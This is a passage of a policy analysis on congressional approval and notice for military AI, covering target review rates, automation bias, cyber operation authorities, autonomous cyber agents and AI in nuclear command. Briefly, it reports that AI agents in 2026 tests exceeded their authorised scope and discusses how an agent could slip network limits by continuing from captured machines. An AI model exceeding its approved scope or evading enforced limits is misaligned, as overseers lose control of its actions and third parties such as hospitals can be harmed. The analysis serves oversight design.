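In both campaigns the first notice came on time, and the administration then used its own definition of hostilities to avoid the consequence of that notice. Senator Gillibrand's bill would allow the same tactic, because the Pentagon would normally decide what counted as a category's first operational deployment. A shorter deadline would not prevent this, but a definition based on an observable fact, such as the first time an officer used a program's output to plan a real strike, would leave less to argue about.

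### Minutes per target

Rumsfeld had to consider about 50 strikes in a war of several weeks. AI could propose far more than that in a day. Ten officers who each work 12 hours without a break have 7,200 minutes between them, so the average time they can spend on each proposal is 7,200 minutes divided by the number of proposals.

| Recommendations per day | Minutes for each, with 10 reviewers | Reviewers needed to give each 18 minutes |
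|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 | 3 |
| 400 | 18 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 25 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 125 |

American engineers reportedly expect targeting systems to increase the number of targets from 400 to 5,000, though these figures are not necessarily daily totals. With the same staff, officers would have less than 90 seconds to check each target, too little for a careful check. If two officers had to agree on each target, each would have 43 seconds.

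A high rate of strikes is compatible with human review of each one. By the Pentagon's account, software helped American forces hit 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours. If one person spent half an hour reviewing each target, the work would take 1,000 hours in total, or about 10 or 11 people working at any moment, which a large headquarters could manage. To judge the review, one would need to know how many people did it, how long they took and how often they rejected a target.

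More time may also not be enough, because people tend to accept advice from machines. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers distinguish enemies from civilians in a simulated drone mission. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

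Medical studies from 2025 suggest that experts are less easily misled by AI, but that they still sometimes follow its bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The specialists did better overall with the AI, but in about 7 per cent of cases they abandoned a correct assessment because of its bad advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, although it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors trained in using AI diagnosed written cases with a chatbot's advice. Those given some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the rest.

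The people in these studies were not choosing targets in a war, and a trained targeting officer might do better or worse. He might be more careful because a missile cannot be called back, but he may also have a commander waiting for his decision and no way to check the intelligence himself. The studies still undermine the assumption that adding a human can only remove errors. A reviewer can also drop a correct judgement of his own because the machine disagrees.

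A threshold like Rumsfeld's could save senior officials' time. If one in 400 strikes needed high-level approval, 5,000 recommendations a day would give a senior officer 12 or 13 to consider, which is manageable. But if the program that recommends targets also estimated civilian deaths, it would effectively determine which strikes the officer saw. An error that made a crowded building look empty would endanger the people inside and also prevent the officer from reviewing the strike. A separate team or model should make the estimate, and the officer should also see a random sample of strikes from below the threshold.

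### What a written approval should record

The 2003 strikes on Iraqi leaders involved a mistake that only approval of the method was likely to catch. The United States located some of the leaders by intercepting their satellite phones. According to the manufacturer, the phone's position was accurate only to within 100 metres, so the caller could be anywhere in an area of about 31,400 square metres. An official reviewing a single strike would have seen a set of coordinates and a precise bomb, but one approving the method could have asked how precise the coordinates were. The answer would have applied to every strike that used the method.

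Officers in the field would still have to check each target, so a senior official who approves the method should also set conditions for those checks, including a daily limit on recommendations based on the number of reviewers.

Both kinds of approval should make claims that investigators can later compare with events.

| Record | Approval of a targeting program | Approval of a strike |
|---|---|---|
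| What exactly was approved | Software version, missions, places and kinds of target | Target, weapon, time and place |
| What the signer expected | Error rates in good and bad conditions; how often reviewers should reject a recommendation | Probability that the target is present; expected civilian deaths |
| What the signer saw | Test results, including the worst, and any dissent | Intelligence and its age, and whether software proposed the target |
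| How much review took place | Minimum staff and time per recommendation | Who reviewed it, for how long, and what they changed |
| When to stop | A result that suspends the approval | New information that cancels the strike |

The department would have to keep records of rejected proposals as well as approved ones, or it would repeat the problem with Rumsfeld's 50 approvals. It could also insert known errors into training exercises and count how many the reviewers caught. The committees would learn more from a result such as 60 errors missed out of 100 than from an assurance that a human remains in control.

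The last row of the table matters most for a system that operates quickly. Nobody halted the leadership strikes during the main fighting in 2003, partly because the process for assessing results was, in one Central Command official's word, "broken". Suppose the approval had included a prediction that one strike in five would kill its target, and a requirement to pause if the results made that implausible. At that success rate, the chance of 14 misses in a row is less than 5 per cent. Officers keeping count could have stopped after the 14th miss, with 36 strikes still to come.

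## What does approval cost in speed? Cyber operations

A cyber operation often depends on a flaw that the target could fix at any moment. If targets fix half of the remaining flaws every 30 days, a quarter will still be usable after a 60-day review, compared with about 85 per cent after a one-week review. Slow approval should therefore harm cyber operations more than almost any other military activity.

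From 2012, the White House decided on the most serious cyber operations through a slow process in which other agencies commented first. In August 2018, President Trump made the process faster by delegating much of that authority to the Secretary of Defense. Officials say the number of operations then jumped, but they have not released figures that would show how much of the increase came from changing who approved them.

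### What had to go to the President

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in 2012. C4ISRNET's *New authorities mean lots of new missions at Cyber Command* (2019) describes the old process as requiring presidential approval for offensive and defensive operations outside American networks. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD-20* is narrower. The President had to approve an operation if the head of the agency conducting it thought it "reasonably likely to result in significant consequences", meaning loss of life, significant damage to property, significant retaliation against the United States, serious harm to its foreign policy or a serious economic impact on it. He also normally had to approve operations likely to have effects inside the United States.

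Many smaller operations probably went to the President too, because of a separate rule about consent. Agencies needed permission from any country where they expected effects, unless they were acting in self-defence or the operation was part of a military action the President had already approved. Only he could make other exceptions. Nobody planning a secret attack on another government's computers can ask that government first, so the press description may have been close to the truth in practice.

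In an emergency, PPD-20 let the Secretary of Defense act against an imminent threat or ongoing attack without waiting for the President's approval, provided the action was limited, intended to be non-lethal and unlikely to have significant consequences. The Secretary then had to report it to the President as soon as feasible.

### What other agencies might catch

Planners under PPD-20 had to coordinate with the State Department and with the CIA's station chief in each affected country. Policy discussions had to cover possible retaliation, harm to the internet's stability and to diplomatic relations, and "intelligence gain or loss".

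Military planners can easily undervalue the loss of intelligence. An intelligence agency might have spent years reading a foreign ministry's email through a hidden opening in its server. If Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, uses the same opening to wipe the server, it may disrupt the ministry for a day but end the agency's access permanently. The agency would bear the loss from an operation that benefits Cyber Command, so there is good reason to give the agency a say.

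The State Department makes a similar argument about diplomacy. Offensive operations often run through private companies' equipment in countries that are not the target. According to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*, the department and other agencies complained that the 2018 policy gave too little weight to diplomacy, human rights and this private infrastructure. The policy also largely prevented the State Department from telling the countries involved about the operations.

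On the other side, James Lewis of the research institute CSIS told CyberScoop that the State Department had "hobbled" operations under Obama by taking a long time to agree. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser in 2018, wrote in his memoir that he found cyber operations "frozen solid". Both sides could be right, since the same review can stop a reckless operation and delay many sensible ones. But their public arguments are mostly about kinds of risk and delay. Weighing them would require knowing how many proposals the reviewers changed or rejected, and how many opportunities planners lost while waiting.

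Senior approval could have been faster. PPD-20 noted that building access to a target could take "considerable time and effort", so the White House could have reviewed many operations while engineers prepared them. The directive also called for policy decisions broad enough to guide later proposals with the same risks. But it set no deadline for deciding on a proposed operation, so an agency that objected could delay it by withholding agreement.

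### Moving the decision to the Pentagon

National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13) replaced the old process in August 2018. The memo is classified, but the Pentagon's general counsel said in 2020 that it allowed the President to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive operations. Major General Charles Moore, Cyber Command's director of operations, told reporters in 2019 that agencies could act "within very specific confines as given to us by the president". So the White House could approve the limits in advance and leave individual operations within them to the Pentagon.

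Moore also said the new process required close coordination with other agencies. In *CYBERCOM’s Out-of-Network Operations*, the law professor Chesney (2019) took this as a sign that those agencies might still review operations, but cautioned that fewer of them might take part or that their objections might carry less weight.

President Biden's officials spent much of 2022 arguing over how much of the delegation to keep. Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, urged Biden to leave NSPM-13 alone for the sake of "speed and agility", according to WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2022). By November a revised memorandum was ready for Biden's review, and officials said it kept key parts of the Pentagon's authority. But the Pentagon would have to send the White House details of its plans well in advance, and other agencies could challenge an operation through a documented process.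 Not every operation would have to wait for their agreement.

The rules may change again. Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported that the second Trump administration planned to re-examine NSPM-13. That same month, Congress barred the use of funds to modify the authorities of Cyber Command's commander, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). That ban might not stop a president from changing what he delegates to the Secretary of Defense, the commander's superior.

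### From "less than two fingers" to 8,000

An unnamed senior defence official told reporters in April 2019 that operations had increased after delegation. He said he could count those conducted in "8, 9, 10 years under the old decision process" on "less than two fingers", and that there had been "many more" since mid-August 2018. He and other officials declined to say how many.

Chesney found the low figure implausible at first, because Cyber Command had been running an active campaign against Islamic State. He suggested that the official might have counted the whole campaign as one operation, or left out operations that supported an existing war. The text of PPD-20 makes the second explanation quite likely, because it allowed commanders to use cyber operations within a military action that the President had already approved. The official's count also reflects more than the effect of PPD-20,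 because it covers eight to ten years and the directive was in force for less than six.

Later figures come from named officials but are no easier to interpret. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then Cyber Command's acting head, reported more than 6,000 successful operations in 2024, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Increasing Operations, Acting Commander Says*. General Joshua Rudd, who now leads the command, reported more than 8,000 missions in 2025, 25 per cent more than the year before. Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) noted that he did not elaborate.

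The figures of 8,000 and "less than two fingers" do not show that delegation increased operations several thousandfold, because they may count different things. The official was apparently talking about operations with effects outside American networks, whereas Rudd's total may include defence and preparation, and probably counts small tasks. For comparison, CyberScoop reported only 27 "hunt forward" deployments, in which the command's teams search a willing ally's networks for intruders, in about four years to March 2022. The 25 per cent rise also came while NSPM-13 was still in force, so operations can increase without a new approval rule.

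Several other changes in 2018 made operations easier:

- **The law.** The annual defence act, signed in the same month as NSPM-13, classed clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the covert action statute. It also authorised "active defense" against China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to WisPolitics' *Cyberspace Solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture*.
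- **The force.** Cyber Command had added a national mission force in 2014 and a task force against terrorists in 2016, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History*. It became a full combatant command in May 2018.
- **The doctrine.** The Pentagon adopted "persistent engagement", the idea that its cyber forces should be in constant contact with opponents, often outside American networks.

Any of these could have increased the number of operations even if the President had continued to approve them. Officers at the time credited the combination of changes. Major General Timothy Haugh, who led the national mission force, said that his teams had previously been confined to the Pentagon's own network. C4ISRNET attributed the command's new freedom during the 2018 midterm elections to both the statutes and NSPM-13.

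Even so, White House approval probably did hold back operations, since Bolton, Lewis and the unnamed official all describe a process that approved very little. But all three wanted the military to have more freedom to act, and none of them gave a figure for the delay. A before-and-after comparison of the median number of days from proposal to decision, for one kind of operation, would be much stronger evidence. It should include proposals that planners withdrew, because a slow process discourages people from seeking approval.

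Even a reliable count of operations would not show what was lost through the delays. Jim Langevin, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, asked in 2020 for measures of success "beyond simply the number of operations conducted". Success can be hard to establish. Trump attributed power cuts during the January 2026 raid in Venezuela to a cyberattack, but experts told CyberScoop that the physical attacks alone could plausibly have caused them.

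Approval may no longer be the main constraint. In September 2026 Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian official for cyber policy, said commanders request more than the force can deliver: "The demand far exceeds the supply we have" (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). If the force is already fully occupied, faster approval mostly changes which operations it carries out. AI could let the same number of people run many more operations, which would make approval the bottleneck again.

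### What Congress hears afterwards

No existing law on military cyber operations requires advance notice of an operation. The current duties and the one that Senator Gillibrand's bill S. 4656 would add cover different events.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who hears | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 394 | Any military activity in cyberspace | Congressional defense committees | Quarterly briefing |
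| 10 U.S.C. 395 | A sensitive military cyber operation | Congressional defense committees | Within 48 hours after |
| 10 U.S.C. 396 | Using a cyber capability as a weapon | Congressional defense committees | Within 48 hours after |
| S. 4656 (not law) | First deployment in the category of AI for cyber operations with outside effects | Armed services committees | 15 days before, or within 48 hours after in extraordinary circumstances |

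Section 395 classes an offensive or defensive cyber operation as "sensitive" if the armed forces carry it out to affect a foreign terrorist organisation or a country, including that country's forces and proxies, and it meets two further tests. First, the United States must either not be in hostilities with the target or not have publicly acknowledged that it is. Second, the operation must be rated medium or high for at least one of four things: collateral effects, intelligence gain or loss, political retaliation, or detection when the military wants to stay hidden. The Secretary of Defense can add operations that do not meet the second test.

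The U.S. Code exempts covert actions, which have their own rules, and training exercises that every affected country has consented to. It does not specify what a section 395 notice must contain.

The hostilities condition means that the same attack can require notice in one month and not in another. A cyberattack on Iran in March 2026, during an acknowledged war, would not have required notice under section 395. According to Trump, those hostilities were over by 1 May, so a sufficiently risky attack in June would have required it. The section never covers an attack on a criminal gang that works for no government, unless the gang is also a terrorist organisation.

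Notice also depends on the risk rating, since section 395 does not require planners to tell the committees about an operation if they rate every risk as low. Congress does hear about operations for which the costs of intelligence loss or political retaliation look substantial, and officials had to weigh both under PPD-20. But it hears after the operation, when an objection can no longer save a source or prevent a diplomatic dispute.

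Section 396 partly fills the gap for acknowledged wars because it has no hostilities condition. It requires the Secretary to report when a cyber capability is used as a weapon, if a military department has approved the capability for that use under international law. Taken literally, this omits the use of a capability that no military department has approved, the case the committees would most want to know about. The committees also receive the results of the department's legal reviews every quarter, but the U.S. Code requires only "aggregated results", so they might not learn which weapon raised a legal problem.

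The military can also break into a network and leave a way back in for a later war. Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argued that section 395 would not change the oversight of such operations when they prepare for a physical attack. Congress has since rewritten the section's definition of the operations it covers, but they must still be intended to achieve a "cyber effect", and quiet preparation may not be. The quarterly briefing should cover this work because the U.S. Code requires it to include clandestine activities, but members could hear about an intrusion up to three months after it happens.

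Neither section 395 nor section 396 includes a penalty for a missing notice or requires an outside audit. A committee checking compliance would have to discover operations that nobody had reported to it. The quarterly briefings could help, because staff can compare the operations described there with the notices received.

Congress also struggled to obtain the rules under which the Pentagon approved operations. In February 2019 the Democratic and Republican leaders of the House Armed Services Committee and its cyber subcommittee wrote to Trump asking for NSPM-13. After months without an answer, Congress demanded it in the defence act that Trump signed that December. Langevin said the administration took over 17 months to provide the documents, according to MeriTalk. During that time, the committees could receive notice of an operation within 48 hours without knowing who was allowed to approve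 it or within what limits.

After finally reading the memorandum, Langevin said he was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place". The secrecy had therefore kept the committees from seeing safeguards that at least one member thought adequate. S. 4656 would partly avoid this problem because its approval rules would be in a public statute.

### One notice for agents that choose their own steps

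The cyber category in S. 4656 covers AI used in operations that are meant or reasonably likely to have outside effects. It is broader than section 395. It includes attacks on criminal gangs and wartime enemies, and it applies whether or not planners think the operation is risky. But the 15-day notice is required only for the first deployment in the category.

That category includes very different programs. One might sort a list of software flaws for a human operator, who chooses one and carries out the attack. An *AI agent* might receive only a goal, such as disabling a server, and then look for a way in, write the code, steal passwords and move between machines without asking anyone. If the military deployed the sorting program first, Congress would receive a notice about a modest aid to human operators and apparently none about the agent.

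The Pentagon is likely to want such agents. Sutton called for "an AI-first organization" in the same September speech, though she also warned about poisoned data and weakened guardrails. *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officials had previewed a plan emphasising AI and offensive operations.

Even a separate notice for the agent could not describe everything it might do. An agent that chooses among three actions at each of ten steps has 59,049 possible sequences of actions, and a real network offers far more choices. In 2026 tests, AI developers' agents exceeded their authorised scope, so approving a mission may not limit what an agent does during it.

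Existing notice rules could miss an agent's unintended effects. If the military sent an agent against a criminal gang and the agent also shut down a hospital's computers in a friendly country, section 395 might not apply, because nobody had intended to affect a country. S. 4656 has a similar weakness for defensive agents. An agent meant to hunt intruders inside the Pentagon's networks would normally fall outside the bill's cyber category, even if it could follow an intruder back to a foreign server. The department would have to decide from its own tests whether that was "reasonably likely".

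The government has been stricter with private companies. A presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026 lets vetted firms hack foreign criminal networks on the government's behalf. According to Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026), before a company acts it needs written approval from the programme's two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security. The directors cannot approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure anyone. Mondaq's *License To Hack?* adds that a company must stop and notify the Justice Department if an operation exceeds its approved parameters.

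Like such a company, an AI agent works out for itself how to reach a goal someone else has set. Congress could treat it similarly, by requiring an approval that lists the networks the agent may enter, the effects it may cause, how long it may run and when it must stop. An official can set these limits before the operation begins, so the agent doesn't have to pause for permission at each step. NSPM-13 apparently applies the same principle to human operators.

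Written limits are useful only if something other than the agent enforces them. Engineers can route the agent's traffic through a server that blocks every address not on the approved list. That protection fails if the agent installs software on a captured machine and continues from there, so the approval should specify whether it may do this and how operators would shut that software down.

A notice to Congress could then report how often the agent crossed its limits in testing. If it did so in 1 run in 100, and the military used it on 1,000 missions a year, members should expect about ten violations a year. Before the first mission, they could ask how bad the worst of those ten might be. They could also require notice within 48 hours whenever an agent left its approved scope, whether or not its operators intended it to.

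## What can approval and notice do for nuclear weapons?

Neither written approval nor notice to Congress can control a decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that the President can order a launch without the agreement of his military advisers or Congress. If enemy missiles were on their way, he might have to decide before they landed, and analysts cited by the Service estimate that he would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the warning, review his options and choose. Congress could not get 15 days' notice of that decision, and a notice 48 hours later would come too late to affect it.

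A president considering a nuclear first strike might have days to consult. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly proposed a bill to bar a first strike unless Congress has declared war, but it has not passed. The bill would not affect retaliation, where the time pressure is worst.

The President can also choose to wait. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* sets out the argument that American forces could survive an initial attack, so he does not have to launch on a warning alone. That weakens the case for using AI to launch faster.

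Controls on AI in nuclear forces therefore have to apply to systems before they enter service. Now is a good time to set them because the Pentagon is replacing much of its nuclear command network, which by some estimates includes 250 separate systems, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Five uses of AI

Besides warning the President and carrying his orders, the network advises him on responses and controls the targeting of the forces, according to the Congressional Research Service. AI could help with each job, but the risks differ:

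- **Executing a launch:** software decides to fire, or carries out the firing without a further human act.
- **Selecting targets:** software chooses what a warhead will hit.
- **Early warning:** software examines satellite and radar data for signs of an attack.
- **Planning options:** software drafts or compares the strikes from which a president might choose.
- **Maintaining communications:** software finds a working route for messages after an attack, or looks for intruders in the network.

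Planning and targeting overlap, because a nuclear strike option consists largely of a list of targets. A program that drafts the option has probably chosen some of the targets.

### What the rules would ban

In its 2022 nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every step critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, as quoted by techyes. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and planning. But the policy allows AI to assist with both, and a later administration can replace it without asking Congress.

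In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, provides no way to check compliance and does not restrict the other four uses. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked this position to a defence bill provision that became section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA.

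Section 1638 is law, but it is weaker than some descriptions suggest. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it ensures human control. The section, headed *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards. These include checking orders from command authorities and the principle that carrying out the President's decision requires "positive human actions". A missile that would fire unless somebody stopped it would violate that principle. But section 1638 does not explicitly ban such a system, set up an approval procedure or require anyone to notify Congress.

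It also includes a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion that imposes no duty, which welcomes AI that could strengthen warning and communications networks, make planning more efficient and help model how the weapons work. Members added that particular care was needed to avoid making the systems easier to compromise.

| Use of AI | 2022 policy | Section 1638 (law) | S. 4656 (bill) | Senate committee's FY2027 text |
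|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executing a launch | Human in the loop | AI should not compromise the need for human action | Banned | Banned in the decision to launch |
| Selecting targets | Human in the loop for critical actions | No specific rule | Banned | Not banned |
| Early warning | Human in the loop for critical actions | Encouraged, with care | Approval, if the Secretary designates it | Not banned |
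| Planning options | Human in the loop for critical actions | Encouraged, with care | Banned if AI selects targets | Not banned |
| Maintaining communications | Human in the loop for critical actions | Encouraged, with care; AI should not compromise the checking of orders | Approval, if the Secretary designates it | Not banned |

The Arms Control Association points out that the Senate committee's text bans AI from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon but not from targeting one. The committee's Republican majority accepted the ban, and a similar ban proposed in 2023 had sponsors from both parties. Neither the Senate text nor S. 4656 has become law.

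The two texts ban different acts. S. 4656 forbids using AI to select nuclear targets or execute a launch, but its ban does not mention the decision to launch. The ban would not cover a program that advised the President to launch if the program neither chose targets nor carried out the order. A separate section of the bill makes it policy that AI may not replace accountable human judgement about the use of force, which would leave the decision with the President but allow the advice.

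The Senate text, by contrast, may prohibit too much. It is modeled on the Coons–Reed bill, which would prohibit using AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon". That wording clearly bans a machine that makes the decision, but it might also ban a program that estimates whether an attack is real, since the President would use that estimate for the decision. Congress probably does not intend to ban warning software, so it should name the acts it wants to forbid.

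"Selecting" a nuclear target is also ambiguous. S. 4656 separately lists "target recommendation for lethal operations" among the uses that need approval. A department lawyer could argue that a program that recommends nuclear targets to a human planner does not select them, and so needs only an under secretary's signature. If another targeting program had already triggered the single notice for that category, Congress would not be entitled to notice of the nuclear one.

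### How the military certifies nuclear systems

The Pentagon has long controlled its nuclear weapons more strictly than S. 4656 would control AI. Its safety standards require adequate security, as well as measures to prevent a weapon from producing a nuclear explosion in an accident and to stop anyone from arming or launching one by mistake or without authority.

Before a new bomber or missile can operate with nuclear weapons, specialists study the safety of its design and procedures, first during development and again before it enters service. They review it again once it is operating. They also draft safety rules for the crews, which senior officials must approve. A unit may not operate the system with nuclear weapons until those rules are in force. Senior approval therefore controls how people may use the system as well as whether it may enter service.

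Equipment and people need separate certification. Engineers certify the aircraft, loading gear, test equipment and software, which can take years. The air force certified the F-35A to carry a nuclear bomb in 2023, yet the Pentagon requested $22.3 million for F-35 nuclear certification in FY2027, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)*. People who work with the weapons go through continuing checks on their health, conduct and reliability, and commanders can remove them from nuclear duty.

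The *two-person rule* forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or certain critical components. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to recognise a mistake or an unauthorised act by the other.

That is a better standard for supervising AI than a promise to keep a human in the loop. An officer who watches a warning program but cannot tell when it is wrong contributes little more than the uninformed guard would. The rule is limited, though, because it governs the people who handle the weapons and the crews who carry out a launch order, but not the President who gives it.

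A change to hardware or software can reopen certification. If engineers want to replace a processor in a bomber's weapons computer, or rewrite a few lines of its code, they must first assess the effect on nuclear safety. Reviewers may find the change trivial. If they instead require more analysis and tests, crews cannot use the changed equipment with nuclear weapons until the reviewers are satisfied. For software that controls critical functions, the air force also has an independent team search the code for ways that a fault or a saboteur could defeat the safeguards.

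S. 4656 does not require an independent search of this kind or a new approval after a software change. The nuclear procedure would also be harder to apply to AI, because an engineer can trace what a line of ordinary code does but usually cannot trace what one of the millions of numbers in a neural network does. Reviewers would have to rely more on testing each new version.

### Six missiles at Minot

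On 29 August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The air force was retiring the missiles, and all 12 were supposed to carry dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear warheads. The bomber stood at Minot overnight and flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next morning. Airmen at Barksdale discovered the nuclear warheads that evening, about 36 hours after the missiles had left storage, and nobody had guarded them as nuclear weapons during that time.

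The air force's investigation found that people had skipped or not finished several required checks. The crew in the storage building did not examine all the missiles, and the crew that towed them away did not verify what they carried. The control centre did not use its records to catch the error. Before take-off, the bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were the dummies.

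The checks at Minot were less safe than they looked on paper because they were not independent. Four independent checks that each missed one error in 100 would together miss only one in 100 million. At Minot, each crew could assume that the one before it had done its job, and all of them worked in a unit where careful checking had become less common. Another signature would have helped only if the person signing had looked at the warheads.

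The air force relieved several commanders, including the colonel in charge of the bomber wing at Minot, and withdrew nuclear certification from about 65 airmen. In February 2008 a Defense Science Board task force led by Larry Welch, a retired general, blamed a long decline in attention to the nuclear mission. It found that officers whose daily work was nuclear weapons held lower ranks than their predecessors had during the Cold War. That finding supports giving senior people continuing responsibility, which a single signature from an under secretary would not provide.

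The reforms took time to work. In May 2008 the same wing failed a nuclear inspection because of weaknesses in its security force. In June Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed the air force's civilian secretary and its top general, after another inquiry found that the service had mistakenly shipped nuclear missile parts to Taiwan. Neither man had approved the flight from Minot. Gates could hold them accountable without a signed approval because they were responsible for the organisation.

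The air force also stopped storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles together, increased inspections and put its bombers and long-range missiles under a new Global Strike Command in 2009. Separate storage is the most useful precedent for AI because it makes a mix-up less likely even when an airman is tired or careless. The warheads' design provided similar protection during the flight, after the human checks had failed. According to the air force, the warheads were never armed and could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

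### When a ban is better than approval

Approval makes sense for a system that officials can test, correct and withdraw after a failure. An AI system that could launch nuclear weapons does not meet that description, because its first serious failure might start a nuclear war.

Testing could not provide enough assurance beforehand. Suppose such a system made one decision a day for 50 years, and Congress would accept no more than a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken launch in that period. The daily chance of a mistake would have to be below about one in 1.8 million. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need roughly 5.4 million simulated days without an error, almost 15,000 years' worth. A computer might run that many simulations, but they would be useful only if they resembled real crises, and nobody has data from a nuclear attack on the United States.

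The main argument for automating a launch is that an enemy might kill the President and cut communications before the United States could respond. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American defence academics, proposed considering an AI system that could direct a response if this happened. They thought an enemy might otherwise be tempted to attack first. The concern is serious, but missile submarines at sea already make it very hard to destroy the country's ability to retaliate. Better communications and clear arrangements for succession to the presidency address the same danger without letting software start a war.

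A ban is also easier to check than a conditional approval. An inspector would only have to find out whether an AI system is connected to the equipment that fires the weapons, not judge whether the connection is safe enough. The ban would still need inspections, because a written rule can fail when nobody enforces it, as happened at Minot. It would be stronger if Congress also refused to fund violations. The 2023 proposal by Markey, Lieu and two colleagues would have barred federal funds for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control.

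The ban needs a narrower definition of AI than the one in S. 4656. The bill borrows an existing legal definition that covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by humans. Read literally, that definition might include the ordinary software that guides a missile after a human has ordered the launch, which Congress presumably does not want to ban.

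Target selection is a less clear-cut case. Approval could work in peacetime, when planners can spend weeks checking a program's suggestions, and the program might find a plan that would kill fewer civilians. In a crisis, nobody would have time to check a new list of targets properly. Congress could ban AI from choosing or changing a nuclear target unless human planners had reviewed that target beforehand. This would be narrower than the ban in S. 4656 and stricter than the Senate text, which does not restrict targeting.

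### Warning and communications

A ban on AI in early warning could make nuclear war more likely. On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused American warning displays to show incoming Soviet missiles. Officers found no sign of an attack in the sensor data and concluded that the alarm was false, but bomber crews had already started their engines. AI that compared the displays with the sensor data might spot such a fault sooner. If it saved two minutes, a president who would otherwise have eight minutes to decide would have 10.

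Reliable communications also give a president more time to decide. A president who fears losing contact with his forces has a reason to give a launch order early. Software that could route messages around a destroyed relay would reduce that pressure. The House committee has shown concern about attacks on these networks. Its report on the FY2027 NDAA calls for a briefing on nuclear security, especially against cyber threats and drones, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary*.

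AI could also make a false alarm more convincing. The military tries to confirm an attack with two different kinds of sensor, usually satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missiles. If one program combined both sets of data into a single estimate, an error in that program could undermine the check that two kinds of sensor provide. A president with minutes to decide may find it even harder to question a machine than the volunteers in Holbrook's simulated drone mission did, especially if the machine reports near certainty of an attack.

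Officials should therefore approve a warning program only if officers can still see the satellite and radar evidence separately and the program has no connection through which it could launch a weapon. Communications software that routes an order should not also authenticate it. Like separate storage for missiles, these arrangements would keep working even if an operator became careless.

Notice is practical for these systems because replacing a warning or communications network takes years, so a 15-day wait at the end would rarely matter. Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association told Responsible Statecraft that Congress was right to make the Pentagon justify new AI tools in nuclear matters. S. 4656 would not reliably require that justification, because the only nuclear uses on its mandatory list are ones it bans elsewhere. Congress could add warning, planning and communications to the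 list and require a notice for each system.

Existing reports to Congress are too infrequent to replace such notices. One report, due every two years, covers plans for the nuclear stockpile, delivery systems and command network. The Senate committee wants to continue it until 2033, while the House bill would require it only every four years starting in 2027. On the House schedule, the Pentagon could introduce an AI warning program, retrain it several times and replace it before the next report was due.

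## Can approval keep pace with software and combat?

An official approves one version of a program for a stated mission, based on tests, and then people change the program or how they use it. Engineers install a newer model. An analyst connects a drone camera that the testers never used. Someone rewrites the *prompt*, the written instructions given to a general-purpose model, to ask for "possible" missile launchers instead of "likely" ones, which could lengthen the target list without any change to the code. A commander takes software tested in a desert and uses it over a city.

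In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon ordered its chief digital and AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach forces within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). Defense Secretary Hegseth, who signed the strategy memo, made this a primary criterion for buying models and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that a model may not do what its users intend.

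A 15-day notice like the one in Senator Gillibrand's bill S. 4656 would take up half of those 30 days. Testing, legal review and the official's signature would have to fit into the other half, unless the department sent the notice while that work was under way.

### Three triggers for a new approval

Congress could require a new approval after every update. This is close to the practice for nuclear weapons, where reviewers assess even small software changes. The rule would avoid arguments about which changes are important, but officials would face so many requests that they might stop reading them.

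A second option is to require approval only after a substantial change. The U.S. Senate text of Senator Slotkin's bill, S. 4113, has a usable definition of such a change, which is one that makes a system's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the Secretary of Defense allowed in an earlier waiver. But the bill requires only a five-day notice after such a change, not a new approval by the Secretary.

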